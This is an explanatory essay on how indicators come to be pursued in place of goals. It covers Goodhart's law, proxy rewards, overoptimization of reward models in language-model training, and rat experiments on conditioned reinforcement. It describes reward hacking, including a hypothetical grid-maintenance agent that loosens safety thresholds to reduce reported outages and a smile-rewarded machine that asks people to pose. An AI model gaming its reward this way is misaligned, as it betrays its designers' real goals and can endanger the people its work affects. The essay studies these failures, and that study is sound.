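# Lost purposes: how an indicator of a goal comes to be pursued in place of the goal

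## What an indicator is, and the two ways it can fail

People who cannot observe or reward a goal directly usually measure or reward an indicator of it instead. An indicator, or proxy, is something observable that usually accompanies the goal. Schools want pupils to learn, so they give marks for tests. Central banks want low inflation, and for a time many of them used the money supply to guide policy. This is convenient and often works, but it can also go wrong in ways that economists, psychologists and computer scientists have described under several names, including Goodhart's law, proxy failure and lost purposes.

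Suppose an engineer wants a machine to make people happy. No sensor detects happiness, so the engineer gives the machine a camera and a program that recognises smiles, and awards it a point for every smile. The goal, meaning the outcome that the designer, trainer or organisation wants, is happiness, and the indicator is the smile. The two usually go together, since people smile more when they are enjoying themselves, but people also smile for photographs and at customers, whether or not they are happy.

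The points are the machine's reward, a number the training process gives it after each action. Training adjusts the machine's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, so that actions that brought more reward become more frequent. If jokes bring smiles and weather reports do not, the policy shifts toward jokes. This is a proxy reward because it is given for smiles, whereas the true reward would be given for happiness itself.

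Many training methods also learn a value function, an estimate of the total future reward to expect from a given situation. Reward and value are easy to confuse. If a machine is rewarded for smiles, its reward is zero while it waits outside a crowded party, but the value of waiting there is high because it can expect many smiles inside.

Something has terminal value to an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) if the agent values it for its own sake, and instrumental value if the agent values it only for what it leads to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, illustrates the difference in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) with a man who wants to give his sister penicillin for her pneumonia. Her life has terminal value to him, but the penicillin has only instrumental value, so if he came to believe that it would kill her, he would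 fight just as hard to keep it from her.

The engineer gives smiles only instrumental value, as a means to happiness. Researchers have disagreed about what value the machine gives them after training. The reward determines which actions training strengthens, but the reward alone does not settle whether the trained machine gives terminal value to happiness, smiles, the points or something else.

### The car door and the chocolate

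The main example in Yudkowsky's essay *Lost Purposes* (2007) is a trip to buy chocolate. The buyer opens the car door in order to drive, and drives in order to reach a supermarket that sells chocolate. A buyer who learns that the chocolate has sold out no longer has a reason to open the car door, and so doesn't.

Some numbers show why. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the shop has chocolate, that the chocolate is worth 10 to the buyer, and that the drive costs 1 in time and petrol. Opening the door costs nothing. The expected utility of going is the worth of each outcome weighted by its probability, less the cost:

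0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7

Staying at home is worth 0, so the buyer goes. The open door is worth 7 as well, because without it there is no trip. Then a neighbour phones to say that the shelf is empty. The chance of chocolate falls to zero, and going is now worth

0 × 10 − 1 = −1

The buyer stays at home. With no trip to make, an open door is worth no more than a shut one, so the phone call has reduced its value from 7 to 0 without changing what the buyer believes about doors. If the call had only lowered the chance of chocolate to 30%, the trip would still be worth 2. The trip stops being worthwhile only when the chance drops below 10%.

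A door-lover likes chocolate as much as the ordinary buyer does but also gives an open car door a terminal value of 2. Before the phone call, both open the door and drive off, so an onlooker could not tell them apart. After the call, neither drives anywhere, but the door-lover still goes out to open the door, because that is still worth 2. The door-lover is treating a means as an end, giving terminal value to something that had only instrumental value. Watching an agent while the door leads to chocolate therefore reveals very little about what the agent values. To find out, someone has to break the connection between the door and the chocolate and see what the agent does next.

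Yudkowsky claims that an agent that reasons by expected utility cannot come to value doors for their own sake. He argues from the simplest model of such an agent, which has a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility for each outcome, and a probability for each outcome given each action. The agent calculates an action's expected utility from the outcomes that might follow. Because only outcomes have utility, the model has no place to record that doors are good, or that anything else has instrumental value. Instrumental value returns when the agent has to plan through a chain of events and saves effort by remembering that a certain step usually leads somewhere useful. Yudkowsky regards that memory as a computational shortcut that the agent should drop wherever the step no longer leads where it used to.

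This is true of the model, almost by definition. But real agents cannot recompute everything from the beginning each time, so they rely on stored values, which go out of date unless something prompts the agents to check them. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* acknowledges that the human brain does not cleanly separate the two kinds of value, and that people probably do not store the whole history of how a thing came to matter to them. A person who has forgotten why something mattered will have trouble noticing when the reason no longer applies.

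*Lost Purposes* also claims that individuals seldom lose track of their own plans, while organisations often do. "I rarely notice people losing track of plans they devised themselves", Yudkowsky writes. Organisations are worse at this because they can reward today only what they can measure today, so they pay for an intermediate step. In the essay's version of the chocolate trip, someone earns a fee for every car door opened and has no stake in whether the driver arrives or anyone eats the chocolate. Each extra link between an action and its result loses some information and some incentive. The essay's real cases, from American school testing to Soviet shoe factories, all involve institutions.

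Yudkowsky offers this as an observation, with no experiment to support either half. The half about individuals covers only plans that people devised themselves. The essay allows for an exception: a swordsman who learned his parries from a teacher without understanding their purpose may not notice when a rule no longer applies. A laboratory rat and a machine that engineers train by reward are in a similar position, because someone else arranged the steps. If such a rat kept working for a signal that no longer brought food, it would show that a purpose can be lost without an organisation, though it would not refute Yudkowsky's claim about people's own plans.

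### Two separate failures

A person who earns a fee for each car door wants the fee, and would leave the doors alone if it stopped. Nobody in this arrangement has mistaken a means for an end, even though the organisation as a whole behaves as if somebody had. "Losing the purpose" therefore covers two different failures, one in which people come to value the means for itself and one in which they pursue it only for the reward.

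One way an indicator can fail is divergence, in which the indicator rises while the goal stalls or falls. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes this as using a metric so heavily that further optimisation becomes ineffective or harmful. Divergence is a failure in the relation between the indicator and the goal, so it can happen whatever the agent values. The other failure, treating means as ends, lies in what the agent values and can happen while the indicator is still an excellent guide to the goal.

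| | The indicator still tracks the goal | The indicator has diverged from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent gives the indicator only instrumental value** | A driver opens the car door to fetch chocolate, and the shop has some. | A city pays a rat-catcher for each rat's tail. The rat-catcher cuts off the tails, sells them to the city and lets the rats go on breeding. |
| **The agent gives the indicator terminal value** | A machine pursues smiles for their own sake, among people who smile only when they are happy. | The same machine discovers that people will smile if it asks them to pose, and it spends the day asking. |

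The rat-catcher, who has real counterparts in colonial Hanoi, collects tails only for the bounty, and wants the money for what it buys. If the city stopped paying, the collecting would stop too. The tails have instrumental value throughout, but for the rat-catcher's ends rather than the city's.

The machine among honest smilers has the opposite problem, if it is a problem at all. It gives terminal value to smiles rather than happiness, but everyone around it is happy, as the engineer wanted. This case is the hardest to detect because nothing in the machine's behavior looks wrong. It stays harmless only while people smile solely because they are happy. Circumstances may change that, or the machine may become able to change it.

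Each failure needs a different check. To detect divergence, someone has to measure the goal separately, by counting live rats or asking people how they feel. To learn what the agent values, an experimenter has to break the link between the indicator and whatever it leads to, as the neighbour's phone call did. Behaviour alone is often ambiguous. A manager who chases a sales figure may want the bonus, may have come to care about the figure itself, or both.

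The two failures also need different repairs. Paying for rat-free streets, if the city could measure that, would fix the rat-catcher's case, because the rat-catcher wants the money. A better indicator helps less when an agent already values the old one for its own sake. Rewarding the smile machine for something other than smiles would help only if the further training changed what the machine valued, and whether it would is an empirical question.

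### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known sayings about indicators are mostly about divergence. In the most famous, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". It appeared in a paper that he gave at a conference in Sydney in 1975 and later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984).

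The regularity Goodhart had in mind linked the quantity of money to incomes and interest rates. As Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?*, research at the Bank around 1970 had found the link stable, and the Bank used the finding to argue for ending direct controls on lending. Within a couple of years the link had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, but held for a narrower one. Other countries had similar trouble, and the worst breakdown was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator. The oil shock and property crash of the early 1970s would have upset such links anyway, but they do not explain why the chosen measure should suffer most. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

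Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, had come to a similar view from social statistics. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), a version of which he presented in 1974, he proposed two "pessimistic laws". The more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more apt the indicator will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second law goes further than Goodhart's because it covers harm to the goal itself. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be good indicators of schooling under ordinary teaching, but that once scores became the aim, the tests lost this value and distorted the teaching as well.

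Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. In one anecdote, which comes close to a case of people treating a means as an end, he said the American count of enemy dead in Vietnam became a military goal in itself. But the army also judged its units by the count, so the case cannot show whether officers had come to value the number itself or only wanted a good report.

The version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Strathern drew on a 1996 chapter about accountability by Keith Hoskin, who had already attached Goodhart's name to the idea. Her example was the 2.1, the second-highest class of British degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them. Goodhart wrote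 only that regularities tend to collapse, so Strathern's version is more absolute than his, and it may be too absolute for the evidence. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023), an article comparing such cases across neuroscience, economics and ecology, notes that the failure is often only partial, so a measure under pressure can get worse and still carry some information about the goal.

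## Why an indicator stops tracking a goal once it is pursued

Strathern's version of the law does not explain why a measure gets worse or by how much. Both depend on how the indicator relates to the goal and how hard someone pursues the indicator, regardless of what anyone values.

### Four routes to divergence

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways an indicator can stop tracking a goal. The regressional kind occurs because an indicator rarely matches the goal exactly, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of a team that drafts basketball players on height alone and ends up with some who play badly.

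In the extremal case, an indicator tracks the goal over the usual range but not outside it. Near the ground, wind speed rises regularly with height, so height is a fair indicator of wind. Above the atmosphere's boundary layer, the relation changes, and a builder who keeps going higher for more wind can no longer rely on it.

In the causal route, someone changes the indicator in a way that does not advance the goal. For example, a teacher can raise marks by altering the register, without teaching students anything. The adversarial route requires a second party with different aims. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, British officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the reward.

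Regressional and extremal divergence can arise when someone only chooses among existing things, whereas causal divergence requires someone to change them. Real cases often combine several routes. For example, the cobra breeders had aims of their own, and breeding also let them produce dead cobras without reducing the number of live ones.

Regressional divergence seems the easiest kind to guard against, because someone who knows how large the errors usually are can discount a high score accordingly. Extremal divergence is harder to foresee, because the data come from the range where the indicator still worked.

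### How much of a high score is error

A short calculation shows the size of regressional divergence. Suppose that a pupil's test score is the pupil's knowledge plus luck on the day. Measure each from its average, so that zero is average, and suppose that the two are independent and follow the normal, bell-shaped curve. Among pupils who score x, the expected knowledge is

x × variance of knowledge ÷ (variance of knowledge + variance of luck)

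The variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If both standard deviations are 1, a score of 4 predicts knowledge of

4 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 2

If luck has a standard deviation of 2, its variance is 4, and the same score predicts only

4 × 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.8

In the first calculation, knowledge accounts for only half the score because a score of 4 is much more likely to come from some knowledge and some luck than from extraordinary knowledge alone. On the normal curve, knowledge of 2 with luck of 2 is about 55 times as likely as knowledge of 4 with no luck.

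A school that gives a prize to the top scorer should therefore expect the winner to know less than the score suggests, but it has no reason to choose anyone else. If knowledge and error have equal spreads, a score of 6 predicts knowledge of 3, so pupils with higher scores still know more on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the same formula and concludes that if this were the only kind of error, the goal would always rise with the indicator. A case in which the goal falls needs another explanation.

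An indicator's error can be zero in most cases and huge in a few. Suppose that luck plays no part in the scores, but a clerk mistakenly adds 10 to one score in a thousand. If the school admits everyone who scores above 2, about 4% of those admitted have mistyped scores, and the average knowledge of those admitted is 2.27. If the school raises the bar to 4, so few pupils know enough to pass that those with mistyped scores make up 97% of the intake, and average knowledge drops to 0.13.

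With a bar well above 10, knowledge would begin to count again, since a typing error alone would not be enough to clear it. That may never happen if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average goal among the selected cases falls back to the population average as the bar rises, so extreme selection does no better than picking at random. If the error has thin tails, like the normal curve, and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal rises without limit instead.

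*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a worse outcome when errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. If the error's tail is thicker than the goal's, a higher score among the top scores predicts less of the goal.

Kwa and colleagues wanted to know whether this threatens language models, which developers often train by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model. Because the reward model makes mistakes, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The penalty depends on the KL distance (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares the probabilities P and Q that the new and old policies give to each answer:

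KL distance = the sum, over all answers, of P × log(P ÷ Q)

Heavy-tailed errors can defeat this penalty. A policy can behave almost exactly as before except that, with a small probability c ÷ t, it gives an answer whose score exceeds some huge number t. The average reward then rises by at least about c. As t grows with c fixed, the KL distance shrinks towards zero, because such answers were already common enough under the old policy that making them slightly more likely adds little to the distance. The average reward can therefore rise without limit while the answers, on the whole, get no better.

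To test whether real reward models have this weakness, Kwa and colleagues had one called Starling 7B-alpha score 16,000 texts from the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normally distributed. The team also searched directly for texts that Starling would score very highly. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL distance of 13.35. Choosing the highest-scoring ordinary answers would have raised it far more at the same distance. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out heavy tails, but the results suggest that failures other researchers had already seen in such training have a different cause.

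Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on the goal. In their example, the goal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The indicator is exact unless the goal is between −1 and 1, where it has normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of the goal, and its tails are thin. Yet the very highest scores come almost entirely from cases where the goal is between −1 and 1, because a large error there is more common than a large value of the goal. Selecting only the very highest scores therefore gives an average goal value no higher than 1.

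### What the indicator leaves out

Raising an indicator can also take resources away from the parts of the goal it doesn't measure. A teacher who spends an hour on exam technique has an hour less for anything the exam leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot an indicator that counts only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world until the indicator can rise no further.

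Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the goal is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. The table follows one possible path. It starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and assumes that none of the four amounts can drop below zero.

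| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Indicator | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| **Goal at its peak** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| **Later** | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| **Indicator at its peak** | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The indicator and the goal rise together at first, partly because the system still has unused attention. After the goal peaks, each further gain in revenue and engagement quality adds less to the goal than the resulting loss of diversity and well-being takes away.

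Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the omitted attributes always end up at their minimum if the process settles down. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it, move the freed resources to an attribute the indicator includes, and score higher. They also prove that, under a further condition on the goal and the resource limit, the goal's value eventually falls below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

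These proofs assume that the indicator never changes, that the robot pursues it to the end, and that the robot can control the attributes it ignores. They also assume that every attribute uses resources. If diversity used none, the robot would have no reason to destroy it.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, Neth accepts that attributes omitted from the indicator decline, but denies that this alone proves harm. Suppose the goal is happiness plus beauty, the indicator is happiness alone, and limited resources mean that 2^happiness + 2^beauty cannot exceed 20. Maximising happiness then produces about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. A world that began with 3 of each falls from a total of 6 to 4.25, but one that began with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25. The poorer world gains because beauty cannot go below zero, so it loses only 2 of beauty while gaining about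 2.25 of happiness.

Neth also objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for unlimited harm excludes every goal with a limit on how bad things can get. Indicators can still do damage when there is such a limit. Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some attribute the indicator omits is above its minimum today, and that every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Where this condition holds, maximising the indicator must eventually leave things worse than doing nothing would have. A university department that counts publications meets the condition if no number of insignificant papers would be worth as much as its present research.

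This condition is more believable, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion because it states that nothing could make up for the loss of the attribute. The model adds an explanation of why the loss should be expected. As Neth acknowledges, it also describes only the long run, so it doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

### Which proxy rewards are safe to pursue

An indicator might do harm long before anyone has maximised it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, therefore ask whether any improvement in the proxy reward could make the true reward worse. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

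proxy reward of A > proxy reward of B, but true reward of A < true reward of B

Both figures are expected totals. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy reward is unhackable, so changing the policy in a way that raises it can never lower the true reward.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room at 1. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, it earns 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values at 2. This proxy reward is hackable because the robot earns more for the result the owner values less. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, this reversal can't happen, even though the proxy reward still omits the kitchen.

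A proxy reward that ignores differences in importance can also be safe or unsafe, depending on how large the differences are. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each room it cleans, while the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2. Cleaning any two rooms is then better for the owner than cleaning any one, so the proxy reward is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the robot still earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning only the kitchen, but the owner gets 2.5 instead of 3.

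These safe cases depend on the robot either cleaning a room or not. If it can also choose at random whether to clean a room, the proxy reward that omits only the kitchen becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic gives a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten gives an average proxy reward of only 0.9 but an average true reward of 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, if an agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. If the agent is limited to a finite set of policies, less trivial unhackable pairs of rewards always exist.

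Almost every practical proxy reward is therefore hackable, but the definition of "unhackable" is very strict. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy reward hackable, even if training would never produce either policy or the loss would be tiny. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open the question of when a hackable proxy reward is safe in practice, for example under limited optimisation.

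### Pressure and counter-pressure

Whether an agent finds the harmful policies depends on what drives its search. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, Yohan John and colleagues describe a regulator, which may be a government or a process such as natural selection, that rewards or selects agents according to an indicator. The agents can produce that indicator in several ways, some of which do little for the goal. Feedback favours whatever raises the indicator, which creates pressure for the indicator to diverge from the goal.

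This can happen without anyone intending it. John and colleagues apply the account to schools and firms, but also to embryos that compete for a parent's support through a chemical signal. The signal indicates an embryo's quality, and selection can strengthen the signal without improving the embryo.

An indicator diverges from its goal only when nothing counterbalances or constrains the pressure on it. A city that pays for rat tails could send inspectors to look for rat farms, and the number of tails would then be a better guide to the number of rats killed than it would otherwise be. This helps explain why many imperfect indicators go on working. It also makes the account hard to test, because any failure or success can be explained afterwards by how strong the counter-pressure was. Predicting the outcome would require measuring the two pressures separately and in advance.

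### From disappointment to catastrophe

A badly chosen indicator may waste effort without doing serious damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) looks for the conditions under which it does far worse. The paper studies rewards that depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent achieved it.

Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot with an untrained, random policy will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A supremely capable robot that maximises an arbitrary reward might rearrange the whole world to suit it. They set a threshold between the values of these two outcomes and call anything below it catastrophic. Their later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), refines the idea by comparing the agent's results with what would happen if nobody deployed it. A robot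 that breaks a vase does worse than no robot, but a catastrophe would undo much of what people had built up.

The main theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* sets a minimum on how much information about the true reward a safe proxy reward must contain:

bits of information ≥ (1 ÷ attainability) × (a factor that grows as safe outcomes become rarer)

Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable of the outcomes being considered if it tried. It matters because a designer who describes one safe outcome also has to provide fallbacks in case that outcome turns out to be impossible. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer needs to list about a million of them.

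Marklund and colleagues give the practical example of an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such possibilities to list.

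The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is unrealistic, since a person who objects to one blackout will object to a similar one. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that it would still require an enormous amount of information.

The bound depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, arbitrary optimisation is worth about 0.01, and attainability is one in a million. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which would be easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues get millions or billions of terabytes because they think specifying even one outcome might take terabytes. Nobody has measured the relevant quantities for a real system, so we can't tell from the theorem how close the danger is.

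### Stopping in time

In these models the damage comes from pursuing the indicator too far, which suggests pursuing it less. Marklund and colleagues prove a result that supports this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. As long as some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others, then however little information the designer can supply, some proxy reward, optimised to some limited degree, does better than an uninformed policy. The proof shows that a suitable limit exists, but not how to find it.

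In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the goal rises and falls as language models are optimised against an indicator. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in place of people, and its score served as the goal. For indicators, they used its preferences to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimised language models against these indicators in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest indicator score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher.

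The goal rose and then fell under both methods while the indicator kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the original policy, the goal's gain closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The number α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. In best-of-n sampling, the goal peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve from data with n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it with n up to 60,000. Because the goal fell, simple regressional error cannot have been the only cause.

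Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its score on the goal peaked at almost the same KL distance. The usual KL penalty made training settle at a shorter distance but did not improve the score at any given distance. Its effect on the goal was therefore the same as that of early stopping, which means ending training before the score has fallen far. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.

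Later researchers have found similar curves with other methods. Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train a language model directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits this training, using GPT-4's judgments of the answers to measure the goal. Removing the explicit indicator therefore did not solve the problem. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve it either, and may have made it worse.

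*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of preference data to the calculation. The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the goal and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as indicators. The paper's formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and held across model sizes, noise levels and optimisation methods.

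Developers can also cap the reward itself. This removes the heavy tail, so a single absurd score can no longer dominate the average. But a cap can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a machine that trades shares. Its profits really are heavy-tailed, and if its reward stops at a fixed amount, a ruinous loss lowers the reward no more than a large one does.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the indicator as circumstances change. In their model, this can lead to the best achievable state, but only if the designer knows how much each attribute matters at each moment and the robot leaves alone the attributes the indicator omits. Neth doubts that people could meet these conditions, since they use indicators precisely because they cannot measure everything they care about.

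Early stopping is less demanding, because people only need to know whether the goal is rising or falling and to stop when it falls. This was easy to see in the experiments on language models, because another model gave a score for the goal at every step. Outside such experiments, as Neth notes, the harm may appear late or have some other cause, and observers may not be able to tell which. Early stopping therefore works only if people check the goal itself often enough to notice when it starts to fall.

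## How rats and other animals come to value signals of food

A rat that has learned that a light comes on shortly before food will often press a lever just to switch on the light. The rat seems to treat the light, which only indicates food, as an end in itself. Rats are simple enough that an experimenter can test this by presenting the light without food and seeing whether the rat stops pressing the lever. Psychologists have run such tests since the 1930s, but the interpretation of the results depends a good deal on what "valuing" the light means.

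### How value moves from food to the signals before it

Many explanations start from temporal-difference learning, a rule that computer scientists also use to train machines. The learner keeps an estimate of the value of each situation. Whenever one situation leads to another, it corrects the earlier estimate:

change in value = learning rate × (reward + next value − current value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the amount by which things turned out better or worse than expected. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the learner corrects at once.

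Suppose that a click comes before a light and the light comes before food worth 1. Both signals start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting, so food later counts as much as food now. On the first trial, the light gains

0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.5

The click gains nothing on the first trial because the light is still worth 0 when it follows the click. On the second trial, the click leads to a light worth 0.5, so the click rises to 0.25. The table shows the values at the end of each trial. The food stops after the third trial.

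| Trial | Food | Value of the click | Value of the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| **2** | Yes | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| **3** | Yes | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| **4** | No | 0.6875 | 0.4375 |
| **5** | No | 0.5625 | 0.219 |
| **6** | No | 0.391 | 0.109 |
| **7** | No | 0.25 | 0.055 |

On the fourth trial, the light loses half its value, but the click's value keeps rising. The learner updates the click's value when the light comes on, and at that moment the light is still worth 0.875. The light's value drops only afterwards, when the food fails to arrive, so the click's value doesn't start to fall until the next trial. Decreases in value move back along the chain one step at a time, just as increases did, so a learner of this kind could still seek the click after the food had stopped coming.

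The light never gives reward in this example. Its value of 0.875 is only a record of what it usually leads to, like Yudkowsky's remembered shortcut. If the light had become rewarding in itself, worth 0.2 whenever it appeared, its value would level off at 0.2 once the food stopped, instead of falling to zero.

Under this rule, the learner corrects a signal's value only when it meets the signal again. If the food becomes disgusting while the light is off, the light's value stays at 0.875 until the learner next sees the light. An animal that instead predicted the food and considered how much it wanted that food now would lose interest in the light at once.

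Psychologists test for this difference with a method called outcome devaluation. They train an animal with some food and then make it dislike that food while the signal is absent, usually by letting it eat and then injecting lithium chloride, which makes it ill. They then bring back the lever or the light but give no food, so the animal cannot learn anything new about the consequences. If it responds less than before, its behaviour depended on how much it now values the food.

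### Four ways a rat might value a signal

The statement that a rat values a light could mean at least four things, and they lead to different predictions.

| | What happens in the rat | After someone spoils the food | After many signals without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stored value** | The rat keeps an estimate of how much reward the signal promises. | It seeks the signal as before, at least at first. | The estimate runs down to zero. |
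| **Cue attraction** | The signal itself draws the rat, which approaches and handles it even if this achieves nothing. | The pull may follow the old value of the food or the rat's present need. | The pull weakens, perhaps slowly. |
| **Habit** | A familiar situation sets off a familiar act, whatever the act leads to. | The act continues. | The act dies out for lack of reward. |
| **Terminal value** | The rat wants the signal for its own sake. | It seeks the signal as before. | It goes on seeking the signal. |

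A rat that carries on after its food is spoiled is not looking ahead to its meal. It could be guided by stored value, habit or terminal value, and this test can't distinguish them because the rat would carry on in all three cases.

### Working for a signal alone

A conditioned reinforcer is a signal that an animal will work for because it has accompanied food. In 1938, Bugelski taught rats to press a lever for a food pellet that came with a click. When the food stopped, rats that still heard the click kept pressing longer than rats that heard nothing. But the click also made the test more like the training, so the rats that heard it may simply have been slower to notice the change.

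González, Seitz and colleagues (2021), in *Elements of a Compound Elicit Little Conditioned Reinforcement*, avoided this problem by using a lever that their 24 rats had never seen. The rats first had 128 pairings of a sound and a flashing light with a sugar pellet. They then had two half-hour sessions with the lever, but pressing it never brought food. Each press produced the sound and light together for ten seconds for one group, only the sound for another, and a sound that had never come before food for a third.

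The rats that could bring back the whole signal pressed far more than the others. The familiar sound alone led to hardly more pressing than the unfamiliar one, so the rats were working for something close to the exact signal that had come before food. However, a sound with a flashing light may interest a rat more than a sound alone, which weakens the comparison.

*Preconditioned cues have no value* (Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum, 2017) tested whether the order of training matters. All the cues were sounds, and their roles were rotated among the rats. In the first experiment, 22 rats heard sound A followed by sound B twelve times, and later got sugar pellets after B. When the rats could press one lever to hear A and another to hear B, they worked for B but not for A. In the second experiment, 15 other rats learned first that B led to sugar and then that A led to B. These rats worked for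 A about as much as for B.

The temporal-difference rule predicts this result. If A leads to B while B is still worth 0, A gains no value, just as the click gained none on the first trial. If B is already worth something, part of its value passes to A. The result is harder to explain by supposing that the rats looked ahead to the food, because the rats in the first experiment expected food when they heard A, and went to the food tray, but would not work to hear it.

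Nathaniel Daw, a reviewer whose comments the journal published with *Preconditioned cues have no value*, doubted that working for a signal is a pure test of stored value. The method doesn't prevent a rat from pressing for a signal because it looks ahead to the food. Sharpe and her co-authors agreed that no perfect test exists. They pointed to experiments in which rats worked less for a signal after the food lost its value, so looking ahead must sometimes play a part.

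Making rats averse to the food addresses the objection more directly. In *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) paired a signal with sugar water and then paired the sugar water with illness. The rats still learned to press a lever that produced the signal, even though they no longer wanted the sugar water it indicated. This shows that a single animal can lose the purpose of an act without being part of an organisation, at least when an experimenter has arranged the steps.

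Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, goes further, concluding that the signal has become an end, valuable "as such, and not as a means to get food", and that the experiment proves learning can add new rewards to an animal's list. In this report's terms, that means the rats had given the signal terminal value.

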